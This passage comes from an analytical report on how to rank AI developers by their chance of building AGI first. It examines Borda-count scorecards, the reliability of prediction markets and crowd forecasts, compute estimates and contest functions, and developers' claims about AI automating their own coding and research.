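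Averaging ranks is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting method in which each voter ranks all the candidates. With five candidates, a first place earns 4 points, a second place 3, and so on down to 0. If each of the five factors counts as a voter, Google wins with 15 points, ahead of Anthropic with 12 and OpenAI with 11.

A weakness of the Borda count is that the order of two candidates can depend on a third who has no chance of winning, which voting theorists call a failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Meta and xAI are the irrelevant alternatives here, since Google beats both on every factor. In each direct comparison with another developer, including Google, Anthropic wins on three of the five factors.

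Anthropic's three wins don't establish that it should rank above Google, because Google's advantages in data and compute may be large. But the analyst needs to judge the size of each advantage directly, because in a Borda count the size of Google's advantage in data depends on how many other companies happen to rank between the two.

A mean rank also isn't a probability, so an analyst can't pool it directly with the Metaculus forecasts. One way to convert it is to make each developer's probability proportional to e^(−k r_i), where r_i is the developer's mean rank and k controls how much a better rank matters. With k = 1, Google's chance would be 43%, and with k = 3 it would be 79%. Nothing in the scorecard supports choosing either value. Analysts could estimate k by comparing many old scorecards with what happened later, but even then the result would only be the chance of leading at the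 end of 2026, not of being first to AGI.

### What a ranking should publish

Readers can check a ranking only if it includes the date of every reading and the weight of every source. It should also show how often the order changes when the weights vary. If the five weights in the FutureSearch scorecard are drawn at random, with every combination that adds up to 100% equally likely, Google comes first in about 66% of draws and Anthropic in 34%. With Meta and xAI left out, Anthropic comes first in 61% and Google in 39%.

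OpenAI never takes sole first place in either version. On every factor, the average of Google's and Anthropic's ranks is at least as good as OpenAI's rank, so at least one of those two companies always matches or beats OpenAI overall. This result is more robust than the order of Google and Anthropic, but it still depends on the author's ranks being right. A fuller test would vary the ranks too, especially where the author calls developers tied.

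A ranking based on probabilities should give each developer a range as well as a central figure, as FutureSearch did for the dates when start-ups might catch up. The table below shows one possible ranking of this kind, based on the November 2025 readings from Metaculus and Manifold. The last column is calculated by varying the weight on Metaculus evenly from 0% to 100%.

| | Chance of building AGI first, equal weights | Range between the two sources | How often it leads the three when the weights vary |
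|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 29.3% | 24% to 34.6% | 73% |
| OpenAI | 25.1% | 21.2% to 29% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 15.1% | 12% to 18.2% | 0% |
| Anyone else | about 31% | 26% to 35.7% | not ranked |

Google ranks ahead of both OpenAI and Anthropic in 73% of the weightings. Its chance of building AGI first is a separate figure, 29.3%. The ranges understate the uncertainty because they show only how far two small crowds disagreed, and both crowds could be wrong in the same direction.

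## How reliable are the prices and crowd forecasts?

Crowds have done well at predicting which developer would top a leaderboard days or months later. They have no comparable record on AGI. A few hundred dollars can move the price of an AGI contract, and traders gain little by correcting it when the payout is years away.

### Track records on leaderboard questions

Good Judgment Open has repeatedly asked which developer's model would rank first on Arena's text leaderboard. The table shows the Brier scores of four of its forecasts. The Brier score adds up the squared errors for all the options, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2.

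| Deadline | Date of forecast | Favourite | First on Arena | Brier score | Score of an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | At the close | Google, 84% | Google | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 14 November 2025 | At the close | Google, 93% | Google | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 29 May 2026 | February 2026 | Anthropic, 34% | Probably Anthropic | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 13 November 2026 | January 2026 | Google, 41% | Almost certainly Google | 0.44 | 0.83 |

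The favourite won every time, but the first two questions required little skill. Good Judgment Open had 128 forecasters on the September question and 67 on the November one, and both final forecasts came within about a day of the deadline, when Google was already first. A rule that gave the current leader 90% and split the rest equally would have scored 0.01 on both questions, slightly better than the crowd on average. Such a rule is easy to pick with hindsight, however.

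The November 2025 forecast also benefited from the timing of its deadline. The crowd gave xAI a 0% chance, but NDTV Profit's *Smartest AI?* reports that two versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 took the top two places within days of the deadline. If the deadline had fallen while xAI was ahead, the same forecast would have scored 1.87.

The earlier forecasts are a better test. In January 2026, Good Judgment Open's crowd gave Google a 41% chance of ranking first on Arena on 13 November, OpenAI 20%, xAI 14% and Anthropic 13%. Google was back in first place by mid-October, according to *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. For 9 to 15 November, the site reported Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 1,526, Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,522, and Meta's best model at 1,511. Even if Arena had counted Meta as tied for first, Google would have won on its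 higher score.

But Google did not lead all year. On 21 August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was first with 1,508, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI's best model was 18th. If Anthropic had still been first in November, the January forecast would have scored about 1.00, worse than an equal split. One result can't show whether 41% was the right number.

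Good Judgment Open asked its crowd which company would be first on 29 May. On the question's first day, the crowd gave Anthropic a 34% chance, Google 29.5% and xAI 22%. Anthropic was probably first on 29 May, since it won Polymarket's contract for the end of the month, two days later.

### Forecasts of AI progress in 2025

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, reviewed a larger test of forecasting, an AI Digest survey in which 421 people predicted how far AI would progress by the end of 2025. They forecast the best scores on five benchmarks, changes in OpenAI's own risk ratings, the revenue of three developers and the level of public concern.

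| | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
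| Americans who call computers or technological change the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. FrontierMath was easier to forecast than its row suggests, because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the top score to 24%, and the organisers added o3's results to the reference figures several weeks after the survey opened.

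The crowd did much worse on revenue. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The reviewer puts the true total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters also expected revenue to double or triple, when it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

Forecasters gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. A question about AGI that stays open for decades could easily become impossible to resolve too.

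The survey had no question about which developer would do best. Even the revenue question combined three companies' revenue, so a forecaster could have predicted the total correctly while ranking the companies in the wrong order. The review is decent evidence that a crowd can predict test scores a year ahead, but it provides no evidence about whether a crowd can rank developers.

### From near questions to AGI

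Forecasters can extend recent trends in test scores and leaderboard positions, but they have no such trend for AGI. When AGI arrives and who builds it first may depend on a new training method, a law or a chip shortage. A crowd could be excellent at extending trends and still have no idea which of these will matter.

Leaderboard questions also give forecasters feedback every few weeks, so they can learn from their mistakes. Much of their confidence comes shortly before a question resolves. In Good Judgment Open's *Will a Google large language model (LLM) be ranked first* (2025), the forecast chance of Google leading on 12 December rose by about 22 percentage points in a month, to 96%. For AGI, nobody yet knows when the equivalent final month will begin.

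Checking a probability such as Alphabet's 33.1% on Metaculus takes many settled questions. Suppose one crowd's 33% favourites win 33% of the time and another's win only 25%. Telling the two crowds apart with reasonable confidence would take well over 100 independent questions. Monthly leaderboard contracts would take around ten years to produce that many, and their results wouldn't be independent, since one strong model can win several months in a row.

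### Thin trading

Kalshi's contract on any company announcing AGI had about $4,100 of open interest in April 2026. Open interest is the total of unsettled contracts that traders hold. With so little money in a market, one small order can change the price.

In the following invented example, the highest offer to buy is 56 cents. These are the offers to sell:

| Price | Contracts for sale | Cost of buying them all |
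|---|---|---|
| 58 cents | 100 | $58.00 |
| 61 cents | 150 | $91.50 |
| 65 cents | 200 | $130.00 |
| 70 cents | 300 | $210.00 |

The midpoint is 57 cents. A buyer who takes the first three lines spends $279.50 and moves the midpoint to 63 cents, because the cheapest remaining contract costs 70 cents. The buyer may have inside information, or may just be enthusiastic after a product launch.

An order like this would also affect a ranking. If it had raised the price for an announcement by any company before 2030 from 57% to 63% in spring 2026, OpenAI's maximum share of first announcements would have fallen from 77% to 70% without any change at OpenAI.

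In a busy market, other traders would probably sell until the price came back down. The evidence that busier markets are more accurate is mixed. A 2026 article in the magazine Asterisk examined Kalshi and Polymarket contracts from January 2024 to March 2026. Among contracts that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate, but there was no significant relationship among shorter ones. AGI contracts last for years, so the result for longer contracts is the relevant one, and it suggests that the price of a contract with $4,100 in it is less likely to be accurate.

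The article also reports that Kalshi's 2021 contracts on COVID-19 averaged about $8,000 of trading each. One, on whether Germany would have more than 35,000 cases in late December, traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit and resolved "Yes". The author thinks contracts on which developer has the top model are also not good enough to guide decisions, partly because they rely on Arena's votes. He runs FutureSearch, which sells AI-made forecasts, and used to be chief technology officer of Metaculus, so he has an interest in the comparison.

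### Long waits

Contracts that take years to settle can stay mispriced even if every trader knows the right probability. Suppose a contract has a 50% chance of paying $1 in four years, and a savings account pays 4% a year. The contract is worth about 43 cents today, because 43 cents in the account would grow to about 50 cents over the four years. The opposite contract is also worth about 43 cents, because it has the same chance of paying.

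For a trader who knows that the chance is exactly 50%, buying is therefore profitable only below 43 cents and selling only above 57 cents, because selling at 57 is equivalent to buying the opposite contract for 43. At prices in between, the trader does better to leave the money in the bank.

Page and Clemen (2013) showed in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* that if money grows by a factor b before a contract settles, a trader who believes the event has probability q buys when the price is below q/b and sells when it is above 1 − (1 − q)/b. With 4% annual interest over four years, b is about 1.17.

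| True chance | Buying pays below | Selling pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.7 cents | 16.2 cents |
| 10% | 8.5 cents | 23.1 cents |
| 50% | 42.7 cents | 57.3 cents |
| 90% | 76.9 cents | 91.5 cents |

The price of an unlikely outcome can be too high by much more than it can be too low. A contract on a start-up with a 2% chance of being first could trade at 16 cents, eight times its fair price, without giving anyone a reason to sell.

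Exchanges can narrow this gap by paying interest on contracts as well as on cash. Kalshi was paying 3.5% a year on both in early December 2026, down from 4.05% at launch, according to its *Great deal. Bad graphic design*. At 3.5%, a trader who could earn 4% elsewhere gives up only half a percentage point a year. The price range for a 50% chance shrinks to roughly 49 to 51 cents, and the start-up's ceiling drops from 16 cents to about 4.

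But only eligible users in the United States whose accounts average at least $250 over the month earn this interest, and Kalshi can change the rate at any time. The interest also matters less to the traders who are best at correcting prices. Someone who can make 15% a year on quicker bets would ignore a four-year contract with a 50% chance of paying out if it were priced anywhere between about 33 and 67 cents, even with Kalshi's interest. Page and Clemen suggest this as one reason why the prices of long contracts on Intrade, an earlier exchange, were biased even though it paid interest on balances above $20,000.

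The wait for a payout may also help to explain Kalshi's contradictory prices on 28 March 2026, which were 51 cents for an announcement before April 2028 and 48 cents for one before July 2028. In theory, a trader could buy the later contract for 48 cents and bet against the earlier one for 49 cents. The pair would cost 97 cents and pay at least $1, a guaranteed gain of about 1.4% a year before fees and interest. Few people would bother to do this for a handful of contracts, and traders may not have been able to get the displayed prices.

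### How large is the favourite-longshot bias?

The waiting problem should produce a favourite-longshot bias. Page and Clemen found this bias in 1,787 Intrade markets that began between 2002 and 2007 and had more than 500,000 trades in total. Contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents paid out 87.4%. The bias was stronger more than 100 days before settlement than closer to it. The amount of trading made no significant difference to the bias. This doesn't contradict the *Asterisk* result, because a market can be inaccurate without being systematically biased.

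They fitted a curve that relates the price p to the true chance π:

p = δπ^γ / (δπ^γ + (1 − π)^γ)

They estimated γ at 0.80 and found that δ was not significantly different from 1. If δ is exactly 1, undoing the bias is the same as extremising with a = 1/0.80 = 1.25. This would lower a price of 10% to 6.0%, but OpenAI's 44% only to 42.5%, so the bias matters far more for outsiders than for the leading developers.

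This correction may not fit AGI contracts. The bias was much larger for politics than for other subjects (20-cent political contracts paid out only 10.9% of the time), and nobody knows which group AGI contracts resemble. The longest Intrade market in the sample ran for 649 days. In June 2026, Kalshi's contracts on announcing AGI before 2031 still had more than twice that long to run, and the bias could be larger over such a period.

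The tendency for longshots to be overpriced could reverse near the deadline. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) examined contracts on each day's highest temperature. Longshots were overpriced mainly long before the deadline, but favourites were overpriced in the last 1 to 12 hours, and that error was nearly ten times as large. Simple corrections brought no significant improvement. If leaderboard contracts behave similarly, adjusting a favourite's final price even higher would make it less accurate.

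### Insider trading

Some traders work for the developers they are betting on. In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee who, the company said, used confidential information "in connection with external prediction markets" (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*). OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

This may not be the only case. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, used account age, trading history and bet size to flag 77 positions in 60 Polymarket wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI-related events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new wallets bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome. The Information reported a smaller case from December 2025, in which four accounts made a total of over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release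 a model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

These patterns are suspicious but don't prove anything about a particular trader. One person can own several wallets, and someone who searches past trades for lucky bets will find some that were made honestly. Still, 13 new accounts making the same correct bet in less than two days would be a remarkable coincidence.

The argument for allowing insiders to trade is that they make prices more accurate. If an employee knows that a model comes out on Thursday, their purchases push the price towards 100%, which tells everyone else that the release is more likely. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has said that "people going and having an edge to the market is a good thing", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*.

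But the insider's profit comes from other traders. If they expect to lose to insiders, they will demand better prices or leave, and fewer people will remain to correct the market's ordinary mistakes. Insider trading also harms the developer, because a rival can learn its launch date from the price. Kalshi bans insider trading, and in the same week as the report about OpenAI it banned two people accused of it, including a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast.

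Insiders could also change the outcome. An OpenAI executive who held contracts that pay out if the company announces AGI could win the bet by making the announcement. Page and Clemen cite earlier work showing that markets inside companies can create this incentive. The price might then be an accurate forecast of the announcement, but the market would have helped cause the announcement.

Insiders probably do little to make a ranking of developers more accurate. Employees usually know the most about events that are days or weeks away, and the bets on OpenAI's browser came less than two days before the launch. An OpenAI researcher may know how OpenAI's next model performs, but predicting who will build AGI first also requires knowing what is happening at Google and Anthropic. The main exception would be a developer that already had AGI and was keeping it secret. Insider trades might then be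 the first sign that outsiders saw, although with so little money in the AGI contracts, those trades would be hard to distinguish from ordinary small orders.

### Who takes part

Real money gives people a reason to do research and correct mistakes, but it also discourages bets on distant questions, because the money is tied up until they resolve. Manifold's play money creates a milder version of this problem, since a bet on AGI ties up points that a trader could use elsewhere. Metaculus forecasters don't bet anything, so they have no financial reason to avoid distant questions, but they also lose no money by leaving an old forecast in place.

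It isn't clear which kind of crowd is most accurate. The *Asterisk* article tried to compare the real-money exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket with Manifold and Metaculus but found too few questions in common. It concludes that the real-money exchanges have not been shown to be more accurate. It also says that FutureSearch's AI forecasters beat most human traders on a play-money market in early 2024, using models that are now far out of date. If so, the human traders there can't have been very strong.

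All of these crowds choose themselves, and people who follow AI closely may have a favourite developer. Suppose 40 people think Developer A has a 25% chance of being first, and 20 fans of A think it has a 60% chance. Different methods turn the same 60 opinions into very different forecasts:

| Method | A's chance |
|---|---|
| Median | 25% |
| Plain average | 36.7% |
| Market, if everyone has the same budget | 33.3% |
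| Market, if each fan has twice as much to spend | 50% |

The market figures come from a simple model, which Page and Clemen build on, in which traders stick to their beliefs and spend their whole budget. At 33.3 cents, the fans can buy exactly as many contracts as the others are willing to sell. The price would be the same if the fans were 90% sure, because they have no more money to spend. The fans have no effect on the median, but it would jump to 60% if they became a majority.

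The AI Digest survey shows how unusual a self-selected crowd can be. Its organisers recruited mainly through their newsletter and posts on X. Half the participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. People who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as those who expected them later. But the survey had no question that could reveal a different bias, towards a particular developer.

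The number of options listed can also influence a crowd's forecast. Page and Clemen describe research in which people start by giving every option an equal chance and then adjust too little. In November 2025, Anthropic was at 18.2% on Metaculus, which listed six options (an equal split would be 16.7% each), and at 12% on Manifold, which listed eight (12.5% each). This could be a coincidence, but the lengths of the lists may explain some of the difference between the two sites.

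## How much does computing power count in a ranking?

Some analysts rate developers on computing power, or compute, because it is easier to measure than talent or ideas. The rating depends on what each developer does with its compute and on whether analysts count only chips already running. It is much harder to say how much an advantage in compute raises a developer's chance of being first, and there is little evidence on this.

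### Training, experiments and customers

Developers use compute for the final training runs that produce the models they release, for the many experimental runs in which researchers test ideas, and for inference, which means running finished models to answer customers' requests.

AI developers split their computing power between serving customers and research and development (R&D), which covers training and experiments. The split varies between developers and over time. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between customers and R&D.

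Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. At least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

If progress comes mainly from making models bigger, the size of a developer's largest training run matters most, but if it comes mainly from better methods, compute for experiments matters more. Compute used to serve customers helps less directly, by earning money for more chips.

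Total compute may still be worth counting, because a developer can move chips from one use to another. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". A developer that thought it was close to AGI could shift compute from its customers to its researchers.

### How much compute each developer uses

The best public estimates come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They count compute in H100 equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100. A Google TPUv7 chip, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. All figures below are estimates for December 2025.

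| Developer | Compute used (million H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | Mostly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | Google, which owned about 5 million in total |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | Mostly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | Mostly Meta, which owned about 2.3 million in total |
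| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | Mostly SpaceXAI |

Ranking developers by the chips they own would put Google far ahead and leave OpenAI and Anthropic with almost nothing, even though Google rents many of its chips to other companies, including Anthropic, and needs others for products such as advertising. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts with the 5 million chips that Google owned, estimates that 69% were running, and attributes 46% of those to DeepMind. That share could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 67%, so DeepMind's total is very uncertain.

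OpenAI's figure is more reliable than Anthropic's because OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used that to estimate OpenAI's number of chips, and a separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gave nearly the same answer. Anthropic's figure relies on a rival's estimate of 1.4 GW, which OpenAI gave in a memo to its investors. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill, which was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, which could explain the mismatch.

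The evidence that OpenAI had more computing power than DeepMind is therefore weak. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that OpenAI had more is about 60%.

DeepMind may have had the most computing power for R&D. Epoch AI infers from Alphabet's research spending that DeepMind had roughly 1 million H100 equivalents, though it calls this weak evidence. The half of its computing power that OpenAI used for R&D comes to about 0.9 million. Anthropic would have had between 0.6 and 0.8 million if its R&D share was between 52% and 66%. Those are the minimum shares that Tom's Hardware's figures imply for the first halves of 2025 and 2026.

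The estimates leave out Chinese developers. One sign that these developers have less computing power than American ones is that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### Running, planned and merely announced

Colossus 2, in Tennessee, led Epoch AI's list of data centres in September 2026 with about 946 megawatts (MW). By November it was second, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

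| Data centre | Running in November 2026 | Planned total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | not in the top five |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | not in the top three | 2,263 MW in 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | not in the top three | 1,750 MW in 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | not in the top three | 1,632 MW in 2028 |

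These figures are also estimates, and about one in five is probably wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, so the top two could easily be in the opposite order. Colossus 2 still ranks first by computing capacity, probably because New Carlisle runs on Amazon's Trainium chips. The Trainium2 generation does about a quarter less computing per megawatt than the Nvidia and Google chips that Anthropic also rents.

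Data centre ownership can also be misleading, because the owner may rent its chips to a competitor. According to Heffernan, in *SpaceX*, the company reported 1.4 GW of installed chips at the end of June 2026, but Anthropic rents all of the older Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Once all the rented capacity is delivered, Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month, almost as much as Anthropic's entire monthly compute bill in the third quarter of 2026. From early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so SpaceXAI could take away a large part of its competitor's compute within months.

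Announced capacity is much larger than anything now running. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reported a lease for more than five times the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reported that Texas approved the plant for another OpenAI campus, Stargate Frontier, while the campus was still under construction. Either project could finish late or shrink.

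Anthropic has signed contracts worth roughly $800 billion through 2036, according to Tom's Hardware, which reached that total by adding together firm minimums, upper limits and estimates. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* notes that Anthropic blanked out its own total, and that Reuters had earlier reported at least $518 billion over a decade, calculated on a different basis.

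Money already spent is better evidence than planned spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If it spent the same in the fourth quarter, its 2026 total would be about $29 billion, or 58% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend that year. In 2025, Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI.

Epoch AI estimates that compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If their capacity grew at those rates from the December 2025 estimates, Anthropic would catch up with OpenAI in spring 2027. A ranking for AGI in 2030 should therefore not rely on 2025 figures, but extending these growth rates to 2030 would be no better. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that if the two companies together have 20% of the world's AI compute and grow a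 third faster than the total, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they could hardly grow faster than the supply of chips.

### From a share of compute to a chance of being first

A contest function converts each developer's compute, c, into a probability:

P(i first) = c_i^α / Σ_j c_j^α

The exponent α sets how much compute matters. At α = 0 every developer has the same chance, and at α = 1 each one's chance equals its share of compute. Here are the results for four invented developers:

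| | Share of compute | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 40% | 33% | 40% | 53% |
| Developer B | 30% | 28% | 30% | 30% |
| Developer C | 20% | 23% | 20% | 13% |
| Developer D | 10% | 16% | 10% | 3% |

The formula follows from the constant-rate model of arrival dates, in which a developer's chance of being first is its share of the total rate. If doubling a developer's compute doubles its rate, α is 1. If returns diminish, so that doubling compute raises the rate by only 41%, α is 0.5.

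The right value of α also depends on how much luck matters. If every developer had to solve the same problems and its speed depended only on its compute, the one with the most compute would always win, however small its lead. That corresponds to an extremely high α. The more a breakthrough depends on one team happening to have the right idea, the lower α should be.

With Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025, the formula gives these chances, assuming that one of the five developers is first and that nothing but compute matters:

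| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 24% | 28% | 36% |
| Google DeepMind | 23% | 26% | 30% |
| Anthropic | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Meta | 18% | 16% | 12% |
| SpaceXAI | 14% | 10% | 5% |

Errors in the compute figures can matter more than the choice of α. Moving DeepMind's compute estimate from the bottom of its range to the top, with the other developers' estimates unchanged, raises its chance of being first at α = 1 from 18% to 36%.

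No positive α puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI on these figures, yet Metaculus forecasters had Anthropic ahead in June 2026, by 26.4% to 21.6%. The forecasters may have expected Anthropic to catch up on compute, or thought it used compute more efficiently. An analyst can allow for the second possibility by multiplying each c_i^α by an efficiency factor. At α = 1, Anthropic's factor would have to be about 1.8 times OpenAI's to match the Metaculus odds.

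As with extremising, grouping developers changes the results unless the exponent is 1. Analysts should therefore calculate each Chinese developer's chance separately and then add the chances together.

### Does more compute produce better models?

GPT-5 is the best-known case of a better model from a smaller training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how. Developers first pre-train a model on huge amounts of data and then post-train it to give better answers. Until recently, most of them used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training much more productive, so a developer could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training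 stays at $2 million.

This suggests a low α if c is the compute in the final training run. It is much weaker evidence for a low α if c is R&D compute, because OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. It also expected the drop in training compute to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon match pre-training compute.

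The comparison is also between two models from one company, while α applies to rival companies, so Anthropic is a better test. Epoch AI analyst Josh You believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Anthropic was probably third in compute at the end of 2025, and its models then won eight monthly Arena contracts in a row. The FutureSearch scorecard likewise ranked it last of five on compute and first on model quality.

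These cases show that a developer can lead without the most compute, but they hardly narrow down α. With the December 2025 estimates, Anthropic would beat OpenAI in a two-way contest 45% of the time at α = 0.5, 41% at α = 1 and 32% at α = 2, so an Anthropic win is unsurprising at any of these values. The eight monthly wins also came from a few related models, so they amount to far fewer than eight independent results.

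Successful developers can also buy more compute. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, and the company has since signed some of its largest compute contracts. An analyst who compared developers' compute with their results in 2027 might conclude that compute had made Anthropic successful, even though much of the effect ran from success to compute.

### When AI does the research

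The best argument for a high α is that running experiments could become the bottleneck once AI does most of the research. Suppose A's chips can run 200 experiments a week and B's can run 100, but each company has only enough staff to prepare 50. Both run 50, and A's extra chips make no difference. If AI systems can prepare 1,000 experiments a week at each company, A runs 200 and B runs 100.

There are already signs of this limit. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could not have scaled up GPT-5's post-training much further without more time, more data or more compute for experiments. Mark Zuckerberg promised Meta's researchers "by far the greatest compute per researcher", which makes sense only if he thinks they are short of compute. According to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI has told investors that its compute is an advantage over Anthropic,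 though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

AIs that do research would also need chips to run on, which makes compute even more valuable. But they might choose better experiments, or learn as much from smaller ones. A developer whose AI needed half as many experiments per discovery could keep up with a rival that had twice the compute. Even if experiments are the only limit, α is only 1 as long as the rate of progress is proportional to the number of experiments. It rises above 1 if discoveries make later research faster, or if luck matters little.

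### Start-ups with a tenth of the compute

The leading developers' compute differs by less than a factor of three. The six start-ups in FutureSearch's forecasts are much further behind. FutureSearch forecasts each company's compute, capital, hiring and the date of its first frontier model. It gives a median and a range for each, apparently from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and explains its reasoning for each company instead of using a formula.

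| Start-up | Compute at the end of 2028 | Range | Capital raised by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | 0.9 GW | 0.15 to 1.8 GW | $8.8 billion |
| Safe Superintelligence | 0.29 GW | 0.06 to 1.09 GW | $12.5 billion |
| Discovery Loop | 0.21 GW | 0.01 to 1.15 GW | $6.5 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 0.16 GW | 0.025 to 0.75 GW | $4.5 billion |
| Reflection AI | 0.12 GW | 0.01 to 0.6 GW | $7.6 billion |
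| AMI Labs | 0.028 GW | 0.003 to 0.21 GW | $2.6 billion |

Even Thinking Machines would have less than a tenth of the 10 GW that OpenAI is building towards. FutureSearch expects some start-ups to reach the frontier before others that have more compute. Its median dates for Safe Superintelligence and Reflection AI are in 2031, earlier than for Thinking Machines. Discovery Loop has more compute than Reflection AI in these forecasts, but its median date is 2038, partly because FutureSearch expects it to build on other companies' models.

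Choosing a low α to explain Anthropic's success risks overrating the start-ups. At α = 0.5, the six together would have about 90% of OpenAI's chance of being first, with 1.7 GW between them against OpenAI's 10 GW. On Metaculus in June 2026, the whole "Other" option had only about half of OpenAI's chance. At α = 1, the six would have 17% of OpenAI's chance, and at α = 2 only 1%.

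## What do claims about automated coding and research show?

In a research loop, AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. The FutureSearch scorecard gives extra weight to R&D automation because a developer with a strong research loop might overtake rivals that have more computing power. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published figures on how much of their own work AI now does. The figures suggest that AI does a lot of the work at all three companies, but they are poor evidence of which company is ahead.

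### What each developer measures

| Developer | Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Share of new code that AI writes | 75% | Stated in April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of merged code that Claude writes | More than 80% | May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of AI R&D work that Claude "leads" | 26% | August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Workdays of AI agents per workday of human research staff | 3.1 | Mid-August 2026 |
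| OpenAI | Having an "automated research intern" | Yes, by its own measurements | 6 September 2026 |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code, meaning code accepted into its shared codebase, before February 2025. That month, Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, such as writing a program, running it and fixing the errors.

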